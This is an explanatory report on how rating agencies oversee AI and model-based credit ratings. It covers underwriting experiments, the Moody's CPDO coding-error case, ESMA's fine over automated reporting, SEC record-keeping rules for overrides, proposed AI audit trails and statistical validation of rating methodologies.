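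*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky, complex ones. This weakens the case for automating the easy ratings and leaving the hard ones to analysts. The result may not carry over fully to credit rating, because car lenders have far more past loans to learn from than an agency has defaults, and an underwriter probably knows little about the borrower that the algorithm doesn't. But the gap was also wider near approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, and an agency paid by the issuer has a similar conflict at BBB-.

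### Deciding before seeing the score

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports an experiment on credit committees at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. The experiment ran in eight branches over four months. Each committee consisted of the loan officer who had visited the borrower, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The bank had just commissioned a credit score that used only information already in the application file.

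Committees reviewed each application under one of three randomly assigned conditions. Some decided without the score, some had it from the start, and others had to record a provisional decision first, knowing that they would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change their minds.

Without the score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications, and either passed them to a regional manager or sent the loan officer back for more information. With the score, that share fell by 4.6 percentage points, or more than 40%. Surprisingly, among committees that made a provisional decision before seeing the score, three-quarters of the improvement happened before they saw it, and they almost never changed their decision afterward. They seem to have worked harder on the information they already had because they knew the score was coming. Paravisini and Schoar could not establish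 why, but they suggest that members may have cared about looking like good judges of credit.

Default rates also fell and profits rose in the branches that used scores, compared with similar branches that did not. So the committees don't seem to have simply followed the score and ignored what the loan officer knew.

A rating agency could copy the provisional decision by having the analyst or committee write down a rating before seeing the AI tool's. This should make people think harder, and it guarantees at least one opinion that the tool's rating has not influenced. But it would not reliably catch Halden's missing debt, because an analyst who relied on the tool's figures for the provisional rating would make the same mistake. The analyst would have to work from the accounts, and the agency would have to look into disagreements, which BancaMia's committees hardly ever treated as a reason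 to reconsider.

The Colombian data also show why it is risky to judge a committee by its rejection rate. BancaMia's committees spent less than five minutes on an average application and, when they reached a decision without the score, rejected only 0.3%. But they changed the loan amount in 92% of approvals, so they were using their judgement on how much to lend.

Both experiments involved a score or a recommended limit, which a person can read quickly. A language model also gives paragraphs of reasons, which may make a wrong result more convincing or expose a weak argument that a number alone would have hidden. The lending experiments can't show which of these effects to expect.

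### Keeping reviewers skilled

Reviewers can lose skill if an AI does all the work they would otherwise practise on. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had help from an AI solved more problems and gave up less often than a control group. Once they lost the help, they solved fewer problems than the control group and gave up more often. This later gap may be partly an artefact of how participants were screened. The study excluded people who could not solve basic fraction problems, but someone in the AI group could pass by submitting the AI's answers, so weaker participants probably stayed in that group and were excluded from the control group.

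*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and a simulated assistant. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once the help ended. How often people asked mattered less than how much of the reasoning they still did themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly concluded that loss of skill depends on how people use AI, not just on whether they have it. It found that giving people feedback on how they used the assistant led them to leave less of the thinking to it.

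These tasks were short, and credit analysts have skills built over years that they could lose. The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2025 study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of patients in whom they found such growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review calls the study contested, which seems fair. Critics argued that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures of their skill did not significantly decline. An earlier randomised trial had also found no benefit from this kind of AI, which makes it harder to argue that doctors had come to depend on it.

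There is little evidence of lasting skill loss among experts, but the experiments suggest that analysts should do some of the reasoning themselves. For Halden, an analyst who entered only the debt schedule by hand would still do the part of the reasoning that matters most for leverage.

### A coding error that a committee left alone

The SEC (2010) investigated a case in which people caught an error at Moody's, but the committee responsible for the ratings decided to do nothing about it. In 2006 Moody's began rating a new kind of security, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which sold insurance against defaults by the companies in a credit index and aimed to pay investors a high fixed return for ten years. The insurance it sold far exceeded what its own funds could cover. Moody's built a new model to rate CPDOs, and in September 2006 it gave the first one its top rating, Aaa.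 By the end of the year it had rated notes from twelve CPDOs.

In January 2007 a Moody's analyst in New York was helping with a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) for an American investment bank. The bank's model and Moody's model gave different results, and the analyst, who was asked to find out why, discovered a coding error in the Moody's model. The error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve CPDOs, whose notes had a face value of just under $1 billion. Rating committees had missed it for several months before the comparison with the bank's model led to its discovery.

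Committees in France and the UK then discussed what to do. On 24 January one member wrote to the chair that the risk to Moody's reputation mattered so much that they would rather accept other plausible assumptions than "allow for the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's corrected the code on 12 February but left the ratings as they were. On 27 April the committee voted not to downgrade. The notes were generally performing well, so the members felt they could not justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also considered the bad press Moody's was getting in Europe and the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and they did not want to prove a competitor's criticism right.

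Moody's own rules prohibited it from holding back a rating action because of the effect on Moody's or on investors. The five committee members were senior, knew about the error, and had three months and the authority to downgrade. They did not have a good enough reason to use that authority, since a correction would have embarrassed their employer. The SEC concluded that members believed they could break the rules without anyone finding out.

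In January 2008 the Moody's committee finally began to downgrade the notes and blamed market conditions. The Financial Times revealed the error in May. In July Moody's admitted that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and it dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because the committee had met in Europe and the SEC was unsure whether US law applied. US rules now require agencies to publish notice of significant errors like this one.

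Ideally, the people who decide whether to correct an error should not be the ones who issued the affected ratings, since a correction would embarrass them. This separation matters more when many ratings depend on one model. In a later case, the SEC found that Moody's had weak controls over models it had outsourced from a sister company and used for mortgage-backed securities from 2010 to 2013. Moody's corrected more than 650 ratings, on securities worth over $49 billion, partly because of errors in those models. If every corporate analyst used the same language model to read company accounts, a mistake could spread just as widely.

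### A methodology that went missing for five years

The second case comes from SEC staff, who reported in January 2025 that an unnamed medium-sized agency had left out one or more of the methodologies that applied to a borrower. Several rating committees considered the borrower over about five years without noticing the omission. The chair of another committee noticed it in 2023, and the agency reported itself to the SEC.

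The committees probably had the skill and authority to catch the error, and presumably the time. But they appear to have worked from papers that were already incomplete, and an unmarked gap is hard to see. Each committee may also have been reassured by the previous one's approval. The public disclosure form had the same gap, so investors reading it could not have known that a methodology was missing unless they knew the agency's rules very well.

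The agency's response was mostly sensible. A senior analyst must now attest that the committee's papers are complete, and committees work through a more detailed checklist. They record which methodologies they used and why, and the chair reviews the disclosure form. These steps make people ask what ought to be there, which exposes omissions. The agency also raised the minimum number of voters so that more analysts would read the papers. This probably does less good, because extra readers of an incomplete file are in the same position as the second reader of Halden's draft. The agency also ordered more training and disciplined some of those involved.

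An AI tool could help with this kind of error, since comparing a list of methodologies with a borrower's characteristics is dull work that software does well. But the tool would need the right description of the borrower. SEC staff separately found that employees at the same agency had not properly identified certain instruments and had therefore left out required analyses. A tool given the wrong category would have listed all the analyses required for a different kind of instrument.

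### Reporting without human intervention

The third case concerns data about ratings. Moody's Deutschland, the group's German rating company, has to send information on its ratings to ESMA, which publishes it on a public platform and uses it to calculate how well agencies' ratings perform. In 2015 and 2016 the company adapted its older systems into a process that was meant to send the data without human intervention. The process used ordinary scripts and scheduling software, not AI. On 30 June 2026 ESMA fined the company €2,145,000 for negligent failures in that process. According to ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2026), the errors affected only the data sent to ESMA, not the company's published credit ratings.

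After each submission, ESMA's system returned a file listing what it had rejected. Moody's software downloaded and stored these files, but people had to correct the errors, and around 2017 the team in charge stopped processing the files. The compliance department found out two years later. By April 2019 the platform was missing 6,639 ratings and 87,483 rating actions, such as upgrades and downgrades.

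Moody's had planned other safeguards but never built them properly. The software was supposed to hold back a report on individual ratings if the accompanying descriptive report had failed, and to keep a log of what it had sent. It was also supposed to email staff, including compliance, after every attempt. Nobody in compliance reacted when the emails didn't arrive. People seem to have assumed that the lack of emails meant all was well, when it could also have meant that the alerts weren't working.

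Internal audit raised problems, but late. In 2019 it reported that management had resolved no errors for two years, and in 2022 it gave the process an "unsatisfactory" opinion. ESMA's supervisors also found mistakes, including 302 ratings that Moody's had wrongly marked as irrelevant to the performance statistics. Moody's then found 2,400 more with the same problem, but its reply to ESMA in December 2019 covered only the original 302. ESMA learned of the others in March 2024. The CPDO committee had earlier also caught an error without reporting it.

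Moody's argued that automation reduced the need for detailed procedures. ESMA replied that years of uncorrected errors proved the opposite, and that the system "was not self-sufficient and thus required manual oversight". About three-quarters of the fine was for inadequate procedures and controls, and the rest was for the misreported data. The whole fine was a little over 1% of the company's 2025 revenue, so its financial effect may matter less than the warning it gives.

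The company accepted the findings and finished replacing the system in September 2025. That month it found that 11 ratings lacked a default marker because of a human coding error, so the new process still needs watching. But the process now has a named owner, whom the software alerts if ESMA's error file has not arrived by 9 a.m. the next day.

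## Records, overrides and audits

An audit trail is the set of records that lets an outsider, usually an internal auditor or a supervisor who arrives a year or two later, reconstruct how an agency reached a rating. The error files at Moody's Deutschland went unread for two years, but they were still there when the compliance department looked. A committee's reasons for a rating, however, are lost unless somebody writes them down. AI adds to the records an outsider needs, because an AI tool may have chosen the facts that the committee saw.

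### What US agencies must write down

The main US requirement is SEC Rule 17g-2. *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an agency to record which analysts took part in determining each current rating and who approved it. The agency must also keep the internal records behind the rating, including work papers and confidential information, as well as emails and other messages about it. It must keep most of these records for three years and promptly give the SEC complete copies on request. Many bonds last much longer. If Halden sells a ten-year bond, the agency may throw away the papers behind the first rating seven years before the bond falls due.

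Rule 17g-2(a)(2)(iii) covers overrides only for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans or other assets. If a quantitative model was "a substantial component" of the rating process, the agency must record its reasons for any material difference between the rating the model implied and the rating it issued. This requirement dates from 2009. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009) explains that the changes responded to concerns about how agencies rated securities built from pools of assets, particularly mortgages. The CDOs with enlarged AAA tranches that Griffin and Tang studied come from the same period.

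A finance company might lend Halden's customers money to buy pumps, then bundle the loans into securities. If the agency's model implies AA for the top tranche and the committee assigns AAA, the agency must record why. For Halden's own bond, the scorecard indicated BB+ and the analyst recommended BBB-. If the committee had agreed with the analyst, this part of the rule would not have required the agency to record a reason, because the bond is an ordinary corporate one.

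Other obligations fill some of the gap. US law requires agencies to have effective controls over whether they follow their own procedures, so an agency that promises to document its adjustments can be held to that promise. In January 2025, SEC staff reported a failure of this kind at a medium-sized agency. The agency had adjusted a quantitative factor beyond the range in its published methodology and had no explanation on file, although its policy called for records detailed enough for a later review. In the UK, the FCA expects analysts to justify, document and disclose any divergence from a methodology, whatever kind of debt they are rating.

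### Tool or model

The override rule depends on the word "model", which Rule 17g-2 does not define. Agencies draw their own line between models and what they call analytical tools. Roughly, a model turns information into an estimate of credit risk, such as an expected loss or an indicated rating, while a tool helps an analyst handle information without estimating risk. A spreadsheet that adds up Halden's debts is a tool, but the scorecard that turns its ratios into BB+ is closer to a model.

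Whether an agency calls software a model or a tool matters because models get more scrutiny. Models are part of the methodology, so the board approves them and the review function validates them every year. This gives an agency a reason to call new software a tool, even if nobody intends to avoid scrutiny. The SEC (2024) announced that its 2023 examinations had looked at how agencies distinguish tools from models and how they approve each. Four uses of AI show where the distinction is difficult.

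An AI that copies loan balances for the pump-loan securities into a spreadsheet is a tool by almost any definition, because it gives no opinion about risk. But if it copies a balance wrongly, the model will imply the wrong rating. If the committee then issues that rating, the rule doesn't require the agency to explain it, because the rule covers differences between the model's result and the final rating, not between the source documents and the model's inputs.

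An AI reduces a finance company's 90-page report on how it collects late payments to one page. The summary implies no rating, so it can't differ from the final rating, and most people would still call the software a tool. But if the summary leaves out the closure of the company's main collections office, the analyst and the committee may both be too optimistic about the loans.

When an AI suggests a score for management quality, its output goes into the calculation, and the case for calling it a model is much stronger. Someone could object that the score is a judgement about people expressed as a number, so the model isn't "quantitative". Even if the objection fails, it is hard to say whether the score is a substantial component. In Halden's scorecard, financial policy has a weight of 10%. To lift Halden to BBB- on that factor alone, the AI would have to move the factor's score from 11 (BB+)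 to 5 (A+). For a company whose total was 10.6, a move of two notches would be enough. The same software can be trivial for one borrower and decisive for another, so an agency that classifies it once for all borrowers will misclassify it for some.

**Drafting the committee paper.** A draft may contain no score or rating of its own, which makes it the hardest of the four to describe as a quantitative model. It probably also has the most influence, since committee members start from the paper. The internal records that Rule 17g-2 requires an agency to keep do not include drafts, so an agency could keep the analyst's final paper and delete the AI's first version. Nobody could then tell which arguments came from the analyst, or whether the analyst had changed anything. The rule's wording also allows the agency to treat the AI's draft as a work paper behind the rating, which it would have to keep.

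If a different output from the software could have changed the rating, the agency should record the actual output and who checked it. This test is more useful than asking whether the software is a tool or a model. The SEC staff's recent findings suggest that they also look at what software does, whatever the agency calls it.

### When an agency and the SEC disagree

The January 2025 report describes two cases of missing reasons, both involving asset-backed securities. At one of the three largest agencies, the final rating differed materially from the one implied by a model, and nobody had recorded why. The agency already required such records and had controls to ensure they were kept. When it reviewed other committees' papers, it found more gaps of various kinds. The staff recommended measures such as training, which seems a fairly mild response to a failure of existing controls.

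At a medium-sized agency, the reason was also missing, but the agency argued that it didn't need one because the model had not been a substantial component of the rating. After reading the documents and interviewing the analysts, the staff concluded that the model had been substantial, and recommended that the agency define when a model counts as such. Interviewing the analysts was sensible because a manual can classify a model as a minor aid even when the analysts know they would have had no idea what rating to give without it.

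The same agency had no explanation for the adjustment outside its published range. Its board had also approved a methodology but not a quantitative tool that appeared to be used in applying it and to significantly affect ratings. Three of the staff's four findings at this agency concerned how its models fit into the rest of its rating process. The findings are the staff's own, and neither the Commission nor a court has ruled on them.

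The problem also appeared in the previous round of examinations. The law firm Sidley reported in *U.S. SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report* (2024) that a large agency and a medium-sized one had failed to require sufficient records of certain qualitative adjustments by analysts. SEC staff withhold the agencies' names, so an outsider can't tell whether the same firms had trouble both times.

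Sidley was more worried about the staff, who it said were prepared to disagree with agencies about what the agencies' own methodologies meant, even though US law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or methodologies. It cited a small agency whose validation of a model had missed apparent inconsistencies between the model and the methodology. Sidley suspected that the agency simply interpreted its methodology differently. The firm has a point, because if the staff decide what a methodology means, they come close to deciding how the agency should rate.

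The objection is weaker when the staff ask only for reasons. In the dispute over the substantial component, the agency could have kept its rating and written a paragraph explaining it, so the request would hardly count as regulating the substance of a rating.

A better argument against the rule is that it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. An analyst who accepts the model's result writes nothing, while one who departs from it must give a reason that an examiner may read. When analysts are tired and busy, this encourages the automation bias that human review is supposed to prevent. An agency could also ask for a short reason when an analyst accepts an AI's suggested score. Most of these reasons would soon become boilerplate, so it would make sense to require them only where the score could move the borrower across an important threshold, such as BBB-.

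### Overrides hidden in the inputs

An analyst who wants a different rating can change an input to the model, such as Halden's business profile score, instead of overriding the result. This can have the same effect and leaves no override in the file.

The SEC's case against Morningstar Credit Ratings, an agency in the group that bought DBRS in 2019, was about adjustments of this kind. In a complaint filed in February 2021, the SEC alleged that the agency had let analysts make undisclosed adjustments while rating 30 commercial mortgage deals, worth about $30 billion, in 2015 and 2016. The securities in these deals are backed by loans on property such as offices and shopping centres. To rate them, the agency used a model that applied stresses to each loan, meaning assumed falls in the property's income and value. It had told investors about the model. According to the complaint, it had not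 told them that analysts could change the stresses loan by loan, and it lacked effective controls over when and why they did so. Morningstar later settled the case.

Lower stresses lead to lower expected losses, so more of the deal can be rated AAA. Some of the changes may well have been justified. A building with a reliable government tenant on a long lease, for example, probably deserves a gentler stress than the average office block. The SEC's complaint was about disclosure and controls, and an agency can lawfully adjust a model if it tells investors it does so and follows its own rules. But without a recorded reason for each change, nobody can tell whether it was made carefully or for convenience.

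AI could make these adjustments far more common. A tool might propose a stress for each of 60 loans in a pool, and the analyst might accept 52 and edit eight, all in the issuer's favour. If the agency kept only the final stresses, an auditor would not know that the analyst had edited any of them.

Banks face stricter rules when they rate their own borrowers. Many large banks use internal ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. In the European Union, Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires them to document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who may approve it. They must record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the loans with overridden ratings performed, both overall and for each person. The international standards of the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from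 the main financial centres, similarly require banks to track the performance of overrides separately.

These rules cover changed inputs, which the SEC's rule on asset-backed ratings does not, and they also apply to loans to companies like Halden. Strict rules make sense because a bank can hold less capital when it raises a borrower's rating, so each generous override saves it money. A rating agency paid by the issuer also gains from generous ratings, though less directly.

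Rating agencies would find it harder than banks to learn from the results of overrides. If an agency recorded 200 upward overrides of investment-grade ratings, and these companies defaulted at the 0.78% rate over three years that Kraft cites, it would see one or two defaults, too few to show whether the overrides were wise. The agency could learn something from the direction of the overrides before any company defaults. If one analyst raises an AI's suggested score in 45 cases out of 50, a manager should find out why. The analyst may be an optimist of the kind Fracassi and colleagues identified, or the tool may score that analyst's industry too low.

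### The contents of an AI audit trail

Two years after the Halden rating, an auditor wants to know why it left out the $200 million pension deficit. The tool may never have received the page with the pension note. It may have read the note but not counted the deficit as debt. Or it may have reported the deficit correctly, and the analyst deleted it. The final spreadsheet looks the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy.

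To tell them apart, the auditor needs the accounts as the tool received them, the tool's output before anyone edited it, and a record of each edit with a name and a reason. The auditor also needs the prompt, meaning all the instructions given to the tool, including any standing instructions that the agency's software adds automatically and the analyst may never have seen. A tool asked to list Halden's bank loans and bonds would leave out the pension deficit even if it worked perfectly, but one asked to list every obligation that the methodology treats as debt should have included it.

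The record should also include the exact version of the AI model, since developers often replace models and sometimes withdraw the old ones. Running the prompt again is a poor substitute for saving the original output, because even the same version of a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Asking the tool why it left something out is worse, because its explanation may not describe what actually happened.

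US rules already require parts of a full audit trail. Rule 17g-8, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), covers policies for disclosing which version of a methodology the agency used for a particular rating, including its qualitative methodology or quantitative inputs. The methodology version may not identify the AI version. If an agency treats its document reader as a tool, the developer could update the reader several times without changing the methodology version. The table compares the rules with a full audit trail. The last column contains proposals that go beyond the text of the two rules.

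| Item | Rules 17g-2 and 17g-8 | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version of the methodology | Exact AI model and settings, even for a tool |
| Prompt | Not mentioned, but could count as a work paper | Full text, including standing instructions |
| Sources | Internal records that formed the basis of the rating | List of files the tool opened and pages it could not read |
| Output | Work papers, but not drafts | First output, before any edits |
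| Human changes | Not mentioned separately | Comparison of the first output with the final version |
| Reasons | Required for asset-backed securities if a substantial model implied a materially different rating | Required whenever a change, or an accepted score, could move the rating |
| People | Analysts who took part and those who approved | Who ran the tool and who checked its work |

The reasons for an override are the hardest part of the record to get right. A useful reason can turn out to be false, such as "we expect the valve division to be sold by June and the money to repay debt." If June passes without a sale, whoever handles surveillance knows that the reason for the extra notch no longer holds. "The committee took a positive view of management" satisfies a form but can't be checked in this way. Software can save prompts and outputs automatically, but only the analyst can supply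 the reasons.

Agencies also have to save the records when they make a decision. When SEC staff asked a small agency for the model outputs behind certain ratings, it generated a summary report and sent that instead. Some of its other records were incomplete or inaccurate. Language models make this shortcut more tempting, since an agency could have one write an account of any old decision in minutes. The account might be accurate, but it would show what the AI could infer from the file rather than what the committee thought.

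An agency is still responsible for its logs if an AI supplier stores them. Rule 17g-2 allows an outside custodian to keep required records if the custodian states in writing to the SEC that the records belong to the agency and promises to provide copies promptly. A standard software contract may well not include this commitment, so an agency should obtain it before its analysts start using the tool.

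Complete logs create another place from which confidential information can leak. The prompts for Halden would mention the unsigned valve sale, which should stay within the rating team. Sidley noted that the staff had found a small agency storing confidential documents without adequate protection from unauthorised access. An agency that logs everything needs to restrict access to the logs as tightly as it does to the committee papers.

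### Which files auditors open

The FCA expects internal auditors to make recommendations on weaknesses in rating committees and annual reviews, track whether management fixes them, and report to the independent directors or the board's audit committee. Rule 17g-2 requires an agency to keep its audit plans and reports, and all records that its internal auditors identify as necessary for auditing its rating business. So if the auditors decide they need the AI's prompts and first outputs, the agency has to keep them, whether or not an AI draft would otherwise count as a record.

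SEC staff choose files for their annual examinations according to risk. They may consider how large a type of debt is in the market and in the agency's business, how actively the agency rates it, and how likely investors are to suffer if the agency did not follow its methodology. The FCA's 2026 review also sampled firms and their rating and control files, and the FCA may follow up with spot checks.

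A sample can easily miss rare errors. If an agency takes 10,000 rating actions a year and one in 100 lacks a required reason, 50 files chosen at random have about a 40% chance of including at least one faulty file. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 files. Choosing files by risk improves the odds when examiners know which ones are more likely to contain errors. Suppose an AI tool misreads the pension notes of 40 of the 400 manufacturers the agency rates and makes no other mistakes. Fifty files chosen at random from the whole agency would have about an 18% chance of including one of the 40, while 50 chosen from the manufacturers would almost certainly include one.

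The SEC's published factors would not necessarily lead examiners to the manufacturers, however. AI errors may cluster by document format, language or software version, none of which matches a type of debt. Examiners could sample by tool and version instead, but only if the agency had recorded both for each rating. They would also have to compare the figures with the borrower's accounts, because a reviewer who checks only that every required document is present will pass Halden's file with the pension deficit missing.

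Some problems don't show up in the file. Sidley described a large agency where a chair of rating committees had pressed colleagues to assign higher ratings for business reasons. Anyone reading the file afterwards might have seen a proper committee and a valid vote. The agency learned of the pressure through its compliance hotline, investigated, dismissed the chair and reported the matter to the SEC. The methodology that went missing for five years was also discovered internally, when a committee chair noticed it was missing.

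A sample of rating actions also can't include a downgrade that never happened because a surveillance tool failed to flag a deteriorating company and no committee met. Examiners can look for late annual reviews, as the SEC staff did, but a review that relied on the tool and took place on time would look fine. ThinkAdvisor (2018), a news site for financial advisers, reported another kind of omission from examinations that mostly covered 2017. A smaller agency had made a rating but failed to publish it, and the mistake surfaced four months later because an investor asked.

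In the same round, one of the largest agencies found that it had handled too many transactions to properly review the terms of every deal before applying its criteria. It also lacked some required documents. After it obtained them from the issuers, it withdrew a significant number of other ratings because it had insufficient information. AI should be good at reading the terms of thousands of deals, which is tedious for people. But it could also let an agency take on more deals, leaving its analysts just as far behind on checking.

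At least every three years, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviews how the SEC supervises its examination and enforcement staff, including the office that handles rating agencies. An earlier review found that, as of fiscal year 2021, the SEC's framework was generally consistent with federal standards for monitoring internal controls. These reviews cover how the SEC manages its own procedures, so a good result does not mean that its examiners' samples catch most faults at the rating agencies.

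Examinations are also slow compared with AI development. The 2024 round began in late 2023, ended in September 2024 and dealt mainly with ratings from 2023, and the results became public in January 2025. On the same timetable, the SEC's April 2026 staff report would come too early to cover the faster AI rollout at Moody's, and the first findings on that rollout would appear in 2027. By then Moody's may have replaced the AI models involved, and examiners will depend on whatever records it saved.

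## Validating AI used in ratings

An examiner with good records can tell whether analysts followed a methodology, but not whether the methodology works. That requires validation, which tests a methodology or model on many cases, including past ones whose outcomes the agency already knows. Checking Halden's rating involves opening the accounts to see whether the debt figure is right, while validating the scorecard involves finding out whether companies that scored 11 defaulted more often than companies that scored 10.

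A rating can pass one of these checks and fail the other. When the tool missed Halden's pension deficit, the rating was wrong even though the scorecard was sound. With CDOs, an analyst who entered every loan correctly and followed the model exactly would often still have produced a poor rating, because the model underestimated how likely the loans were to default together.

AI makes this division less clear. A tool that reads accounts affects individual files, but it may make the same mistake in hundreds of them. Validation could catch such a mistake if validators include the tool in their tests.

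### What EU and UK law ask of a methodology

Under EU law, an agency's methodologies must be rigorous, systematic and continuous, and the agency must validate them against past results. This includes back-testing, which compares past ratings with what later happened to the borrowers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 447/2012* (2012) sets out what each of these terms requires, and the UK kept the regulation when it left the EU.

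A rigorous methodology includes every factor the agency considers relevant to creditworthiness and supports each with statistical or historical evidence. The agency must explain the weight it gives each factor and, for a qualitative factor such as Halden's business profile, how much judgement it allows. A systematic methodology applies to all ratings of a given type unless there is an objective reason to depart from it. A continuous methodology stays in use until there is an objective reason to change it, although the agency must act promptly on what its reviews find.

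To validate a rating methodology, the agency must have quantitative evidence that it distinguishes weak borrowers from strong ones, and must describe how far the model's assumptions deviated from actual default and loss rates. The agency must also test how sensitive the methodology is to changes in its assumptions, and test it on data not used to build it.

Like the SEC, ESMA may not interfere with the content of ratings or methodologies. It can ask for the default study behind Halden's scorecard, but it can't decide that leverage should have a weight of 35%.

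The Commission wrote these rules long before agencies had language models, but some of the wording fits such models fairly well. A tool that scores the same file differently on different days is hard to call systematic. A methodology may not be continuous if a supplier can update part of it without a decision by the agency. How far the rules apply to a particular AI depends on whether the agency treats it as part of the methodology or only as a tool.

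### Who approves a methodology

A rating agency's review function validates new methodologies and any changes to existing ones, in addition to carrying out yearly reviews. Its duties are set out in component 2.5 of ESMA's *Guidelines On Internal Controls* (2026), which replaced an earlier set for rating agencies on 1 October. The function reports regularly to the board's independent members. Shareholders and staff who work on business development may not carry out this work.

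The guidelines also require review staff to either decide alone or hold a majority of the votes on committees that approve methodologies, models and key assumptions. For example, a committee of four reviewers and three analysts voting on a new scorecard for manufacturers would satisfy the rule. If one reviewer were off sick, each group would have three votes and the committee would no longer satisfy it.

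Two more rules limit people's role in reviewing their own work. Analysts may not help approve or validate a methodology they developed. Reviewers who helped with development, for example by advising on data, may not hold a majority of the votes. If all four reviewers had helped build the scorecard, their four votes out of seven would break this rule, even though they all belong to the right department.

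It is harder to say who developed a methodology that includes a language model. The supplier trained the model, but an analyst probably wrote the instructions defining what counts as debt, and those instructions can decide whether Halden's pension deficit reaches the scorecard. A cautious agency would treat that analyst as a developer and keep them out of the vote. This restriction doesn't affect the supplier, which has no vote, but under the guidelines senior management remains responsible for anything the agency outsources, and the agency should name a member of staff to monitor the work.

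Agencies must make every effort to comply with ESMA's guidelines, although these are not quite law. ESMA adjusts its expectations to an agency's size and complexity, so a small agency might have a part-time review function. The FCA expects much the same in the UK, including a central role for the review function in approving methodologies. It also wants agencies to promptly report any error in a methodology or its application, even if the error changes no ratings.

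### Ranking, calibration and stability

The usual measure of whether ratings put borrowers in the right order is the accuracy ratio. Take every possible pair made up of one borrower that defaulted and one that did not. A pair is in the right order if the defaulter had the worse rating. The accuracy ratio is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. (It equals twice the AUC, minus one.)

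Suppose an agency ranks ten companies from riskiest to safest and two of them default. Pairing each defaulter with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. If the defaulters were ranked first and fourth, the first was rated below all eight survivors, and the fourth was rated below six and above two. The agency therefore ordered 14 pairs correctly and two incorrectly. The accuracy ratio is the difference between those two counts divided by the total number of pairs, which is 12/16, or 0.75.

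| Places of the two defaulters | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 16 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1st and 4th | 14 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1st and 8th | 10 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 5th and 6th | 8 | 8 | 0.00 |

Suppose an agency rates ten borrowers and two default, the ones it ranked riskiest and fourth riskiest. Its accuracy ratio is 0.75. If the second default had been ranked eighth instead, the ratio would be 0.25. The agency should therefore put very little weight on its accuracy ratio. So should an agency with 1,000 borrowers and two defaults, though its ratio would usually move by less.

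The accuracy ratio also ignores how high the ratings are. If an agency raised every company by two notches to please its clients, their order would stay the same and so would the ratio. To catch that, validators compare predicted defaults with observed ones, which is called calibration. Say a model gives 1,000 companies each a 2% chance of default over the next year, so the agency expects 20 defaults, but 31 happen. If companies default independently, the chance of 31 or more would be below 2% with a correct model, so the model is probably too optimistic.

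But companies don't default independently. A recession brings down many at once, so even a good model could see 31 defaults in one bad year. Calibration is also hard to check for letter ratings because they rank credit risk. Validators usually have to compare a rating's default rate with its own long-run average, which requires many years of data.

Stability covers two things. The first is whether ratings stay the same when borrowers' credit quality does. Agencies publish rating transition tables, which show the share of borrowers in each category that moved up or down or defaulted within a year. The second is whether the methodology performs as well in 2024 as it did in 2014, and as well for Polish manufacturers as for German ones. A tool that only repeated last year's ratings would look perfectly stable, so it makes sense to assess stability only alongside the accuracy ratio.

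Validators also have to test sensitivity to assumptions. For Halden, moving ten points of weight from leverage to business profile lowers the total from 11.0 to 10.6, which still rounds to BB+. Leaving out the pension deficit instead lowers it to 10.4, which is BBB-. One missed note therefore matters more for this company than a fairly large change in the weights. Validators who varied the weights but took the accounts as given would conclude that the rating was robust.

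### When almost nobody defaults

All tests that use defaults get weaker as defaults get rarer, and defaults are rarest among the investment-grade companies whose ratings many investment rules depend on. Suppose an agency rates 500 borrowers, each with a true default rate of 0.2% a year. It should expect one default a year, but the chance of none is about 37% (0.998^500). If the true rate is 0.4%, it should expect two defaults, but the chance of none is still about 13%.

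A year without defaults is nearly three times as likely if the true default rate is 0.2% as if it is 0.4%. That is mildly favorable evidence, but far too weak to rule out a methodology that understates the risk by half. The year also has no accuracy ratio, because there are no defaulters to pair with non-defaulters.

Collecting more years of data helps, but slowly. Over five years the agency should expect five defaults at the lower rate and ten at the higher. If it sees seven, it has learned almost nothing about which rate is right, because the chance of seven or more is about 24% at the lower rate and the chance of seven or fewer is about 22% at the higher. Real data would be even less informative because defaults bunch together in recessions.

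An agency can get a larger sample of defaults by testing its whole rating scale at once, but most of them will come from companies near the bottom, as they did in S&P's figures for 2024. An accuracy ratio for the whole scale therefore mostly measures whether the agency can spot companies in obvious trouble. The ratio could be high even if the agency's analysts could not tell whether Halden should be BBB- or BB+.

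The Commission's regulation allows an agency to be exempt from the detailed validation rules where there is little quantitative evidence. The agency must still make sure that its methodologies are "sensible predictors" of creditworthiness, apply its procedures consistently, and deal with any anomalies that back-testing finds. This is reasonable, since an agency can't back-test a methodology against defaults that never happened. It also means that the law requires the least statistical evidence for some of the ratings that are hardest to check in other ways.

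Language models are even harder to validate. The developer would probably replace a model before enough defaults had occurred to test it, and the model's training data may already include what happened to the companies in older test data.

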